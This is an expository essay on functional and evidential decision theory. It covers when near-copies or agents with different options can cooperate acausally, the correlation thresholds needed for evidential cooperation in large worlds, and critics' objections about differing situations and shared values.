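An agent who follows the standard version of FDT defects against somebody who agrees with her 82% of the time. She could allow for some chance that their two methods are identical, but Kollin thinks this chance is too small to help, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and even the slightest difference breaks the link between the agents' choices.

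FDT's proponents clearly want it to relate more decisions than the strict rule does. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote, and say that FDT agents will all vote because they reason symmetrically. They also say that an agent who hates exercise should go to the gym today, because next week's decision will be like this one if there are "no relevant differences" between them. Neither argument works under the strict rule, because ten voters don't have identical beliefs and nobody is in quite the same state from one week to the next. How far a looser rule extends depends on which differences are relevant.

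### If a shared step is enough

One way to identify the relevant differences is to look at the calculations inside the function. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris Leong, 2019) takes subjunctive dependence to mean that two decision processes involve the same calculation. Two processes could share one calculation while differing in others. Perhaps A and B both ask at some point, "Should I cooperate with agents who reason as I do?" and each then works out what the answer means for her own options. If the answer is yes, A funds art and B makes medicines; if it is no, A relieves suffering and B makes paints. This corresponds to the row of the table in which 8 + 4 + 1 makes 14.

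Near-copies can then cooperate as long as their differences lie outside the shared step. Agents with wholly different options can cooperate too, and B's analogous action is whatever the rest of B's reasoning produces from a "yes" at the shared step. The shared step must also determine what both agents do. If A would fund art regardless of the answer, or B's board ignores it, the link between their decisions can't support cooperation.

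Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a slightly different rule, in which A sets her final output directly. The "do" operator leaves everything upstream of that output unchanged, including the answer to the shared question. So if A sets her output to "fund art", B's choice stays the same. To get the cooperative result, A has to apply the operator to the shared question instead. That may be sensible, but she is then choosing between "yes" and "no" rather than between the options she was given.

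It is also hard to say when two steps are the same. Kollin considers agents who follow the ideal theory exactly on a simple class of problems, such as the standard prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it elsewhere. They would seem to share the simple part. But if that part is a table of situations and acts, they share it only if their tables include exactly the same situations. In a comment under Kollin's post, a reader objects that this takes the rules about logical variables too seriously. The reader argues that an agent adds such variables to her model of the world because they help her predict what happens when she decides, so she can draw them as coarsely as is useful. That seems right about how people use models. But if A draws the shared step coarsely, she needs some reason to think that B's choice varies with it, and the reader doesn't give one.

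Kollin also tries letting each agent act as if she were running the ideal theory itself, which lies upstream of both methods. This fails because each agent expects the other to imagine that two ideal reasoners are playing, and therefore to cooperate. Each then sees a chance to defect unnoticed, so both defect.

A looser rule also makes it harder to answer an objection from Schwarz. He describes a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that having them will make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none, so FDT tells him to have them. A strict proponent could reply that father and son surely had different beliefs, so they were not running the function on the same input. Someone who thinks a shared step is enough to link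 A with B can't easily give this reply.

### If dependence comes in degrees

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for weaker connections. They write that if a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated", and their own predictor is 99% accurate. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise have an FDT agent cooperate with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm. Kollin finds no explanation of why a close approximation should suffice. A faulty calculator is still meant to add the same two numbers, so its errors can weaken the connection gradually. But this doesn't show how to measure how strongly two different sums depend on each other.

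Kollin proposes replacing the "do" operator with conditional probability, while still treating the agent as choosing an algorithm's output. The agent then asks how likely the other agent is to cooperate given that its own algorithm returns "cooperate", which is the comparison in the first row of the dollar table. Similar agents cooperate if that probability is high enough, and small differences between them do little to prevent this. In principle, the agents can also face different options, because a conditional probability can relate "fund art" to "make medicines" as easily as "cooperate" to "cooperate". Kollin suspects that different options make cooperation harder in practice, for both EDT-like and CDT-like versions of the theory. Agents who start from different basic principles and improve them over time may also end up too weakly correlated to cooperate under either version.

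This repairs FDT by bringing it closer to EDT. A would have to estimate how strongly the two outputs correlate, and would face all of EDT's difficulties with priors and untested conditionals. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version in a footnote, but don't adopt it because they lack a definition of probability conditional on a false logical sentence. In the Troll Bridge puzzle, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion, many people think the version with the "do" operator gives the right answer. Kollin isn't sure what to conclude from it.

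An FAQ on ECL, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), describes FDT as lacking a clear formalisation, which leaves its extension from copies to near-copies uncertain. It offers only a best guess that FDT's proponents want the theory to recommend cooperating with a near-twin. If the question is still open for near-twins, FDT can't yet provide much support for cooperation between A and B.

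### Whether two agents run the same function

All three answers assume there is a fact about which function an agent runs. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there isn't. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it adds a minus sign to every answer that should have none and omits it from every answer that should have one. The calculator is doing ordinary arithmetic in another notation if the sign has the opposite meaning in that country, but it is computing a different function if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill thinks physical facts about the machine don't determine which description is correct, and that the same problem arises for "similar" algorithms.

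The objection is more serious when the agents have different options. In the prisoner's dilemma, there is a natural dictionary for translating between the players' options, because both can "cooperate". There is no natural dictionary for A and B, because "fund art" could translate as "make medicines" or as "make paints". If the choice of dictionary is arbitrary, then FDT's advice to A is arbitrary too.

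MacAskill also objects to the sudden jumps that FDT seems to involve. Suppose a mindless physical process determines both how people choose in Newcomb's problem and whether there is money in the opaque box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more like a predictor who models her, at some point it counts as a predictor, and a tiny physical change switches FDT's recommendation to taking one box. If A faced a series of agents who resembled her less and less, there would presumably be a similar point at which she suddenly lost her reason to cooperate.

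*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post replying to MacAskill and Schwarz, gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. It proposes a variant called p-FDT, whose agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and what she can expect from it.
2. She looks for a relabelling that turns her own way of deciding into some process elsewhere in the world.
3. She finds the best way of deciding on the assumption that the other process matches hers. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world ignores her choice, as in CDT.
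4. She adopts this way of deciding if it beats what CDT offers, and follows CDT if it doesn't.

If f is her function, g the other process and φ the relabelling, a match means that g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. Here φ⁻¹ translates the other agent's situation into her terms, f produces an answer, and φ translates that answer back. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and flips the sign of the answer. The match holds whatever the foreign sign means. A relabelling can also be partial and can group options together. The post's example is two negotiators from the same culture who may match only in how they respond to a lowball offer. The post accepts the jumps as the points where a usable match appears or disappears.

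This suits A and B much better than the original notation, since φ can map a donation to a production run and the agents needn't have the same number of options. It also makes Kollin's worry about small differences less pressing, because the match has to hold only for the part of the decision that matters. But A still has to decide between the dictionary that leads to medicines and the one that leads to paints. The post's methods for checking a match include comparing code, running both systems on many inputs to see where they diverge, and testing a predictor's record, but A can't do any of this with B. Unless she finds an argument that B matches her in the right way, she follows CDT and keeps her money for relieving suffering. The post predicts that agents will often find no match and doesn't count this as a failure of the theory.

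### Supposing something false

When A supposes that her function returns a different act for x, she is supposing a mathematical falsehood, and Schwarz doubts that this makes sense. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. A could then conclude that B both would and wouldn't make medicines if her function returned "fund art". Schwarz adds that the probabilities A assigns under such a supposition may break the rules of probability, since she would still be certain of elementary arithmetic that rules the supposition out.

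Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures without knowing whether they are true, even though one of the two answers must be impossible. A is in a similar position while she deliberates, because she doesn't yet know what her function returns. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes how this can fail for an agent who reasons by proof, since she may become sure of her act before taking it. It is then trivially true of every other act that "if I do this, something terrible happens", because she won't do it. She may therefore choose an act only because she was already sure she would.

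In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek thinks that most agents can avoid impossible suppositions. Few people know which function describes their decisions. Someone who doesn't know can suppose that "whatever function I run" returns a different act. This is an ordinary possibility, because she might have run a different function. Kocurek argues that this approach gives the answers FDT's proponents want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and a story about a man whom Death can predict. Schwarz makes a similar suggestion about what such agents can suppose.

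In two of those three cases, someone has predicted the agent and would have predicted something else if she had run a different function. But B has never observed A, and would presumably have run the same function even if A had run a different one, so supposing that A runs a different function changes nothing about B. A could treat the fact that she runs a generous function as evidence that B runs one too, but that is EDT's reasoning. To link their choices using FDT, she has to suppose that the function they share returns something else, which is the impossible supposition again.

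Kocurek also has an answer for that case, which he considers mainly for artificial agents with access to their own source code. He treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. The theorist describes the agent's beliefs with ordinary logic, but under the supposition the agent may use "not" and "and" in a non-standard way, so her probabilities can still obey the usual rules. If this works, A can consider each row of the calculator table without falling into contradiction. Choosing a row remains a problem, because Kocurek says that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context.

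Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines EDT and CDT unambiguously using structural equations, which give each variable as a function of others. He also proposes a new theory, under which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. He shows that, under certain assumptions, it performs best in a thought experiment where a single decision theory is imposed on a whole population. One could use equations of this kind to write A's gift and B's output of medicines as functions of a shared step, but one would first have to know that A and B share it and how B's output varies with it.

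## How much correlation an exchange needs

If the agents know which of their acts correspond and how much influence each has on the others, they can calculate whether helping is worthwhile. The size of the population matters less than the argument from a very large universe suggests.

### When everyone faces the same choice

Oesterheld starts with n agents whose choices are perfectly correlated and whose goals have nothing to do with one another. Each can produce b(u) units of value for itself, or b(other) units for each of k agents picked at random. If one agent helps itself, they all do, and it gets b(u), because what the others do for themselves is worth nothing to it. If it helps others, all n do, and each has a k/n chance of picking it. It then expects n × (k/n) × b(other), so helping others is better if

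k × b(other) > b(u).

For example, an agent that can either gain 10 or give 4 to each of three others should give, because 12 is more than 10.

The number of agents doesn't affect the result, because a larger population has more helpers but also more agents for them to help. This also holds when the correlation is weak. If the agent's influence on each of the others is c and n is large, it expects to gain c × k × b(other) from helping. At 1% influence, the total help it gives must be worth more than 100 times what it gives up, whether there are a million agents or a billion.

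### Two agents with different options

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* drops the symmetry in stages, starting from the earlier game in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. At an influence of 0.5, each gains an expected $0.50 by paying, and they would break even at one third.

Now suppose Alice can give Bob $5 by spending $1, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. Alice gains if half of Bob's transfer is more than $1, so he must send more than $2. Bob gains if the transfer is less than half of $5, so he must send less than $2.50. Any sum in between benefits both. Finnveden suggests $2.33 may be the most natural choice, since it leaves each of them about $0.17 ahead.

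To generalise this, let l(A) be what the deal costs Alice and g(A) what Bob's help is worth to her, and define l(B) and g(B) in the same way for Bob. Both gain if

c(AB) × g(A) > l(A) and c(BA) × g(B) > l(B).

If Bob can scale his help up or down by a factor k, his cost becomes k × l(B) and Alice's gain becomes k × g(A). Alice needs k to be above l(A) / [c(AB) × g(A)], and Bob needs it to be below c(BA) × g(B) / l(B). Some value of k satisfies both of them if the lower limit is below the upper one, which means that

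c(AB) × c(BA) × [g(B) / l(A)] × [g(A) / l(B)] > 1.

The fractions in square brackets are Alice's and Bob's leverage, meaning how much each can benefit the other per unit of loss. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. This is also the ratio of Bob's upper limit of $2.50 to Alice's lower limit of $2, so a higher product leaves more room for a deal.

Because the influences are multiplied, a strong influence in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other, as long as neither is zero. The units also cancel, so nobody has to decide how many units of suffering relieved are worth one unit of art to find out whether a deal exists. Dividing the gains fairly may still require that comparison.

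For A, who can fund art, and B, who can make medicines, the influences were 0.56 and 0.57 in the original version of their story. Their leverages must therefore multiply to at least a little over 3. This is satisfied if each can benefit the other by twice as much as it gives up. In the version where A loves gallery openings, the influences were 0.14 and 0.07, so the leverages must multiply to at least about 100.

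The condition assumes that someone can adjust the amount of help. If Bob could send only $3 or nothing, he would lose 50 cents in expectation by sending it, so there would be no deal even though the product is 1.25. He could avoid this problem by sending the $3 with probability 7/9, an average of $2.33.

It also assumes that Bob's help is worth the same to Alice whether or not she helps him. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* compares two prisoner's dilemmas to show why this matters. In both, the players get 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If a lone defector gets 4, this is the $1-for-$3 game again, and the paper puts the threshold at one third, however likely Bob is to cooperate anyway. If a lone defector gets 5, the threshold is between one third and one half, and it is higher if Alice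 thinks Bob would probably cooperate even if their decisions were unconnected.

### When each agent is one of many

In Finnveden's next example, Alice cares only about how many paperclips exist and Bob only about staples. Where Alice lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Where Bob lives, both cost $6. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, so her leverage is 6, while Bob's is 1. If each has an influence of 0.1 on the other, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so no deal is possible.

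Now suppose there are huge numbers of paperclip maximisers ("clippers") in Alice's position and of staple maximisers ("staplers") in Bob's. Alice's influence on each stapler is still 0.1, but she also has an influence of 0.2 on each of the other clippers. Likewise, Bob has an influence of 0.1 on each clipper and 0.2 on each of the other staplers. If Alice makes staples, that is evidence that other clippers are also making staples, and so fewer paperclips. Nearly all of the loss in paperclips comes from them, because her own factory is a negligible part of the total.

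Write n(A) and n(B) for the sizes of the two groups, and c(AA) for Alice's influence on each of the others who share her values. Clippers and staplers both gain if

n(B) × c(AB) × g(A) > n(A) × c(AA) × l(A) and

n(A) × c(BA) × g(B) > n(B) × c(BB) × l(B).

Multiplying the two conditions together cancels n(A) and n(B). If one group can adjust its help, a deal exists when

[c(AB) × c(BA)] / [c(AA) × c(BB)] × [g(B) / l(A)] × [g(A) / l(B)] > 1.

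For the clippers and staplers this comes to 0.01 / 0.04 × 6 = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, so they can trade.

Suppose there are a million clippers and a million staplers. Each clipper gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each stapler gives up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips. If Alice follows the deal, she can expect 250,000 more paperclips from staplers and 200,000 fewer from clippers. If Bob follows it, he can expect 600,000 more staples from clippers and 500,000 fewer from staplers. If there were ten million staplers instead, each would only have to make a quarter of a paperclip, so the terms of the deal can offset a difference in group size.

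It may seem odd that a population can make a deal that two of its members can't, given that the influence between the groups is the same. The difference is in the cost. When Alice is the only clipper, her whole cost is her own sacrifice, over which she has an influence of 1. In a large group, her average influence over the clippers who bear the cost is close to 0.2. Finnveden notes that the formula also works for small groups if c(AA) is an average that includes Alice's influence on herself. With n agents on each side, this average is 0.2 + 0.8/n:

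| Agents on each side | Average influence within a group | Product (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 0.244 | 1.004 |
| 100 | 0.208 | 1.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.200 | 1.50 |

Eighteen agents on each side are enough. Beyond a few hundred, adding more makes almost no difference to whether a deal is possible.

### The ratio that matters

For large groups, an agent's influence on those with other values matters only relative to its influence on those who share its own, so nothing would change if Alice found that all her influences were half as strong as she had thought. If cross-group influence is half of within-group influence on both sides, the product of the two sides' leverages must exceed 4. If it is a tenth, the product must exceed 100, so two sides with equal leverage would each need more than 10.

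Finnveden is fairly convinced that the fraction of influences in the formula is below 1 in all reasonable situations, because agents should generally have more influence on those who resemble them. Finnveden hasn't worked out which beliefs would guarantee this. The fraction can't exceed 1 if all the agents work from the same probabilities. Influence is then the covariance of two agents' choices divided by the variance of the first agent's choice, and the variances cancel in the fraction. For large groups, this leaves the square of the correlation coefficient between the share of clippers who cooperate and the share of staplers who do, and no correlation coefficient can exceed 1. In the example the coefficient is 0.5.

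The fraction can equal 1 even when the influences are weak. Suppose there are many donors like A and many factory owners like B, and the only link among them is Z, whether their kind of reasoner finds the case for cooperating convincing. In the gallery version, A's influence is only 0.14 on each factory owner and 0.02 on each of the other donors, who would mostly fund art anyway. The fraction is still exactly 1. The product of the leverages had to be about 100 for a single A and a single B, but for two populations it only has to exceed 1. The fraction falls below 1 if agents who share values also share other things that affect the decision, and how far it falls is disputed.

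Value systems can also overlap. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, considers a civilisation that can benefit its own values by x or those of a randomly chosen civilisation by 1. Let f be how much it already values the second option for its own sake, and r its average influence on civilisations to the extent that they don't share its values, divided by its average influence to the extent that they do. It should help the other civilisation if

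x < f + (1 − f) × r.

ECL contributes the second term. Finnveden guesses that f is about 0.18 and r about one third, but warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously. With those figures, the limit rises from 0.18 to about 0.45, so help for distant civilisations becomes about two and a half times as valuable. The ratio appears only once in this formula because Finnveden assumes that other civilisations face the same choice with a similar x.

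### How much the agents gain

The formulas so far treat every unit of help as equally valuable. With diminishing returns, the first units are worth the most, so agents with a low ratio may still be able to exchange a little. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* works this out for two value systems, whose supporters can each divide their resources between the two. The supporters settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

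In this model, the supporters of each value system expect a certain proportion of the other agents to support the other one. Doubts about whether those agents reason alike have the same effect as there being fewer of them, so one can read the ratio of the two groups' weights as a ratio of influences. The gains, as a percentage of what each side could achieve alone, are then:

| Weight of the other group relative to one's own | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, with a billion units of resources |
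|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/3 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.5% | 8% |

With square-root returns, the gains fall roughly with the square of the ratio, because each side gives less and also puts less weight on what it receives. At a ratio of one tenth, each side spends about 1% of its resources on the other and gains half a percent. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall much less, since an agent that already spends a lot on its own goals loses very little by diverting some of those resources. A low ratio therefore doesn't always rule out an exchange, but it can make one hardly worthwhile.

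### Whether large numbers make up for weak influence

A 1% influence on each of a billion agents yields Oesterheld's ten million extra cooperators, but an agent also needs to know whose values they hold. Suppose half of the billion share its values. Then five million of the new cooperators hold other values and start helping the agent's, while the other five million share its values and now spend some of their effort on others. If the agent's influence on those who share its values is 10% instead of 1%, the second group grows to fifty million. For the agent's values to gain, each member of the first group must then contribute more than ten times what each member of the second gives up. Adding more agents in the same proportions doesn't change this ratio.

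A model by Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, makes this easy to test. There are a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values and the rest hold values that you neither like nor dislike. Each can create $1 of value for itself or $3 of value spread evenly over everyone. Your influence is 0.002 on each agent who shares your values and 0.001 on each of the others. Chi and Aldred calculate that defecting adds about $21 to what your values receive and cooperating adds about $30. The other rows below change the numbers but keep their method:

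| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $21 | $30 |
| Both influences halved | $11 | $15 |
| Influence on agents with other values cut to 0.0002 | $21 | $7 |
| The same cut, with a thousand times as many agents | $20,001 | $6,540 |

Cooperation still comes out ahead if both influences are halved. If only the influence on agents with other values is cut, cooperating becomes the worse choice, and a larger population makes the resulting loss much greater. In this model, cooperation is better only if the ratio of that influence to the other is above about one third. Chi and Aldred describe the ratio's true size as highly contested.

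A large population does make an agent's own sacrifice negligible beside the effects of everyone else's choices. It also offers a possible reply to the objection that ECL resembles Pascal's mugging, in which someone gives up something valuable for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Oesterheld compares the situation to a box of a million balls. If each ball independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls. Likewise, a small influence on each of very many agents almost guarantees that some of them will cooperate.

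The comparison holds only if the agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another. A 1% influence could instead mean a 1% chance that your choice settles what a billion agents do and a 99% chance that it gives you no evidence about any of them. The expected number of new cooperators is still ten million, but the most likely number is zero, so this case is much closer to the mugging.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

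*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, uses large numbers of correlated agents to argue that an altruist who thinks CDT is probably right should still usually do what EDT recommends. Its example is Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor and doses of a life-saving cure instead of money. One box always holds one dose. The other holds ten if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. Under EDT, taking one box saves an expected 9.9 lives and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking one, whatever the prediction was.

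Suppose you give EDT a probability of 1% and CDT 99%, and weigh each theory's stakes by its probability. Taking both boxes wins, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8. But many other people may face similar choices, and your taking one box is evidence that they will too. This raises the stakes under EDT and leaves them unchanged under CDT. For one box to win, the stakes under EDT have to grow by a factor of more than 11.25. If your influence on each of the others is 1%, that takes more than 1,025 of them, since 1 + 0.01 × 1,025 = 11.25.

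Having more people strengthens the case for taking one box here because they all share the same goal. The altruist values every life saved, whoever saves it, so she counts each additional person who takes one box as a gain. In an exchange, some of the additional cooperators share her values and, by cooperating, do less to advance them.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case with a similar conflict. You are choosing between boxes of money for charity, and your evil twin, whose choice always matches yours, faces the same problem with half the money. He gives his winnings to an "anti-charity" that cancels your charity's work dollar for dollar. Adding the twin halves the stakes under EDT, from $9,600 to $4,800, but leaves them at $10,000 under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, because it would be a striking coincidence if the effects of very many correlated choices nearly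 cancelled out. In an exchange, though, partial cancellation is not a coincidence, because the arrangement itself involves gains from one group and losses from the other.

The wager can still support ECL if the ratio is high enough. With Chi and Aldred's original influences and a thousand times as many agents, EDT favours cooperating by about $10,300, and CDT favours defecting by only $0.97. A 1% credence in EDT is then more than enough for the wager to favour cooperating. If the ratio is too low, EDT also recommends defecting, so hedging between the two theories gives no reason to cooperate.

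A related wager is to act as if correlations are high, because your choice matters more if they are. A commenter on Finnveden's post about distant civilisations objects that this is only a reason to assume you correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of you. Such agents may still share your values, in which case the best way to help them is to pursue those values as before.

If the universe is infinite, both groups may be infinite too, and then neither side of the population conditions is larger in the ordinary sense. MacAskill and colleagues consider a principle that says one act is better than another if it has higher expected value in every region around the agent beyond a certain size. Applied to an exchange, this principle would replace the sizes of the groups with their relative frequency in large regions. They acknowledge that it conflicts with the very plausible principle that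 a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

### What the agents have to know

Finnveden's formula for populations assumes that all clippers have the same costs, opportunities and beliefs about their influence as each other, and likewise for staplers. It also assumes that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive a good deal of variation and uncertainty, but expects that they would make fair deals harder to find.

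The numbers of agents cancel only if both sides agree about them. They might disagree if each agent treats its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. Suppose clippers think there are two clippers for every stapler, while staplers think there are two staplers for every clipper. In the earlier deal, each stapler had to make between 2 and 3 paperclips for every one that a clipper gave up. Now the clippers want more than 4 and the staplers will make fewer than 1.5, so no terms suit both, even though their influences and leverages haven't changed. If each side instead thought the other was more common, the range of acceptable terms would widen.

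The number of different value systems also matters. With two large groups, each member's own sacrifice is negligible because the member has so many counterparts. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* leaves open what happens when there are about as many value systems as agents. If hardly anyone else shares an agent's values, its own sacrifice is again most of what it loses by cooperating, however many agents there are, and its absolute level of influence matters as it did for Alice and Bob alone.

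## The objection that different situations break the correlation

The calculations in the last section started from figures for how much influence agents have on one another. Critics suspect that the true figures are close to zero when the agents are in different situations. Their objection has four premises:

1. One agent's choice is evidence about another's only if similar reasoning settles both choices.
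2. Different options bring different considerations, evidence and temptations.
3. What the agents have in common therefore settles very little of either choice.
4. Any similarity that remains is mostly with agents who share one's values, and nobody needs an exchange with them.

The objection can support a strong or a weak conclusion. The strong conclusion is that A learns nothing about B's factory from her own decision to fund art. The weak conclusion is that she learns too little to change what she should do, or that she can't tell how much she learns.

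The critics mostly defend the weak conclusion. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL is a good practical guide for humans, early AI systems, and probably later systems. In a post he wrote in June 2023, Jim Buhler says he is fully convinced that people should engage in ECL in theory, but thinks it shouldn't change what they do. He published the post later with a warning that it may not reflect his present views, and he also says in it that he asserts his views more strongly than he holds them. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that differences in options are enough to make ECL irrelevant.

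### How much the shared reasoning has to settle

A's choice does seem to be informative about B's only if something influences both, but "settles" is too strong. In the earlier example, Z was the claim that reasoners of their type find the case for cooperating convincing. A's influence was the difference her gift made to the probability of Z, multiplied by the difference Z made to the probability that B cooperates. Suppose Z has a 50% chance of being true and raises each agent's chance of cooperating only from 45% to 55%. Both differences are then 0.1, so A's influence is 0.01, which is small but not zero.

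Her influence is exactly zero only if one of the gaps is zero, which means that whether the case for cooperating is convincing makes no difference to A or makes no difference to B. That is hard to believe of two agents who have thought about the case and could act on it, so the strong conclusion looks false for them. It may well be true of nearly everyone else. Oesterheld is willing to assume that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all on this question, because most have probably never heard of superrationality. He also thinks that people who take such reasoning seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person.

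Multiplying the gaps does strengthen the objection. If the differences between A's situation and B's halve both gaps, A's influence falls to a quarter of what it was, and if they cut both to a tenth, it falls to a hundredth.

### What different situations change

A donor worries whether a gallery is well run, while a factory owner worries about machinery and the price of raw materials. Such differences matter little if they affect only how each agent carries out a decision to help, but they are a bigger problem if they affect what counts as helping.

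In the FAQ's example, you can send another agent any sum of money. The other agent has $1 and three options: spend it so that you receive $10, keep it and give you $1 at no cost to itself, or keep it and give you nothing. You might think anyone would at least give you the free dollar, so only spending the $1 counts as cooperating. But the other agent might think giving you nothing is normal, in which case the free dollar may already seem generous to them. Your generosity may then be evidence only that you will get $1, not $10.

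The agents' evidence can also differ. The FAQ considers distant superintelligences that already know everything humans have done. From their point of view, human choices are fixed, so the superintelligences can't influence those choices. If Finnveden is right that an EDT agent should help those who think they can influence her, humans gain nothing acausally by helping these superintelligences.

Buhler thinks correlation is fragile even between players with identical options. He calls two agents "decision-entangled" if one agent's decision is evidence of a corresponding decision by the other. He argues that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma this requires three things:

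- **Compatible decision theories.** Both agents must accept some theory on which non-causal considerations count.
- **Similar ways of forming beliefs.** Given the same information, they must reach the same beliefs about whether their decisions are entangled.
- **Compatible evidence.** The information they have received must be similar enough to lead them to the same beliefs.

Buhler thinks people overlook how demanding the last two conditions are. Alice, a human, might respond quite differently to the same fact depending on her mood, or on the voice, looks and status of whoever tells her. If two versions of Alice hear it on different days from different people, their resulting beliefs may not be entangled at all.

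He uses his own reasoning as an example. He starts by strongly presuming that his decision and the other player's are unconnected. On an ambitious day he would look for reasons to revise that presumption, work out a new probability and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day he would decide that such reasons are too unlikely to be worth looking for, and defect. He therefore doubts that he is entangled even with slightly different versions of himself.

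This argument shows that influence is weaker than it seems, but not that there is none. Suppose Buhler and a near-copy are each ambitious on 30% of days and defect on the rest. On an ambitious day, each cooperates with probability 0.8 if Z is true and 0.1 if it is false, and Z has a 50% chance of being true. If both were always ambitious, Buhler's influence on the copy would be 0.49. If he knows that he is ambitious today but not whether the copy is, his influence is 0.15. In his post, he treats entanglement as all or nothing for simplicity, but according to an appendix to his earlier work, being unsure whether two agents are entangled is mathematically equivalent to believing that they are partly entangled.

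More importantly, moods weaken Alice's influence equally on agents who share her values and agents who don't. In a large population, only the ratio between these two influences matters, and it stays the same if both become 70% weaker.

The same is true of different options. Many of the agents who share A's values have no money to give, but run factories, teach, or have votes to cast, so her choice is weaker evidence about them too. Different options reduce the ratio only if agents with different values tend to have different options. This was true in Finnveden's example, where every clipper lived in a place with cheap staples and no stapler did. It may often be true in reality, because agents' values affect the positions they end up in. Someone who loves art is more likely to own a paint factory than someone who doesn't.

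So unless hardly anyone shares A's values, the critics also need the fourth premise, that correlation goes along with shared values.

### Shared origins and shared values

Buhler argues for this link by comparing minds with animals. Two species that look and behave alike usually do so because they share an ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes become alike by adapting to similar conditions, which biologists call convergent evolution, but close resemblances of this kind are much rarer. He reasons about agents in the same way:

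- If two agents' decisions are entangled, the most likely explanation is a shared origin, such as shared genes, experiences or mental architecture.
- The genes and experiences that make their decisions entangled probably also have a large influence on what they value.
- So if Alice is entangled with another agent, that agent's values are probably not typical of superrational agents in general.

He expects people to doubt the first step and defends it with a comparison. Alice has just eaten lunch and is about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Nearly everyone would say her decision is more likely to be entangled with that of Alice before lunch than with that of a superrational agent who is picked at random from the whole universe and shares no origin with her.

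They would surely be right, but this doesn't establish the first step. The comparison is about which of two individuals is more likely to be entangled with Alice, whereas the first step is about which kind of agent makes up most of those entangled with her, which also depends on how many agents of each kind there are. Suppose there are 10,000 near-copies, agents as similar to Alice as her earlier self, each with a 90% chance of being entangled with her, and a billion strangers, each with a chance of one in 10,000. She can then expect to be entangled with 9,000 near-copies and 100,000 strangers. With ten times as many near-copies and a tenth as many strangers, she can expect 90,000 and 10,000. A very large universe contains many agents of both kinds, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

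The analogy with animals also has a weak point, because species on Earth resemble one another through common descent, while agents in distant parts of an infinite universe have no common ancestors. If there is a near-copy of Alice there, their resemblance is a coincidence of history, as in convergent evolution. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is an exception, since on that view the branches of the universe share a past. To apply to ECL, the argument has to be about similar histories instead of shared ones.

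The claim remains fairly plausible in that form. A history that gives two agents the same habits of thought will probably give them some of the same concerns. But agents with similar histories can still disagree about a lot. Many people share a language and an education yet disagree deeply about what matters, and siblings who grew up together can end up on opposite sides of most moral questions.

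Buhler's argument also doesn't establish everything the critics need. Alice's correlates could be atypical of superrational agents without sharing her values. They might have an odd mix of values, many of them different from hers. Buhler recognises this and concludes only that Alice's correlates either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict. In the second case, Alice could in principle gain from an exchange, but she wouldn't know what to offer.

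### Whether values and ways of deciding vary independently

Oesterheld holds that decision theories and values are independent in principle. He defends this against some moral realists, who think that moral facts exist and that any rational agent who investigates them will discover them. If they are right, agents who reason well enough to cooperate acausally might all end up with the same values and have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld replies that several decision theories recommend superrational cooperation, so agents needn't have found the correct one to take part.

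His point that a decision theory can serve any goals is clearest in his version of the donation game for 20 sadists, who enjoy nothing but torturing people. Instead of dollars, the players win hours in which they may torture a slave. If they decide in similar enough ways, each player gets more of what they want by cooperating, so cooperation is rational under an acausal decision theory. Morally, each player ought to defect, since this reduces the total amount of torture.

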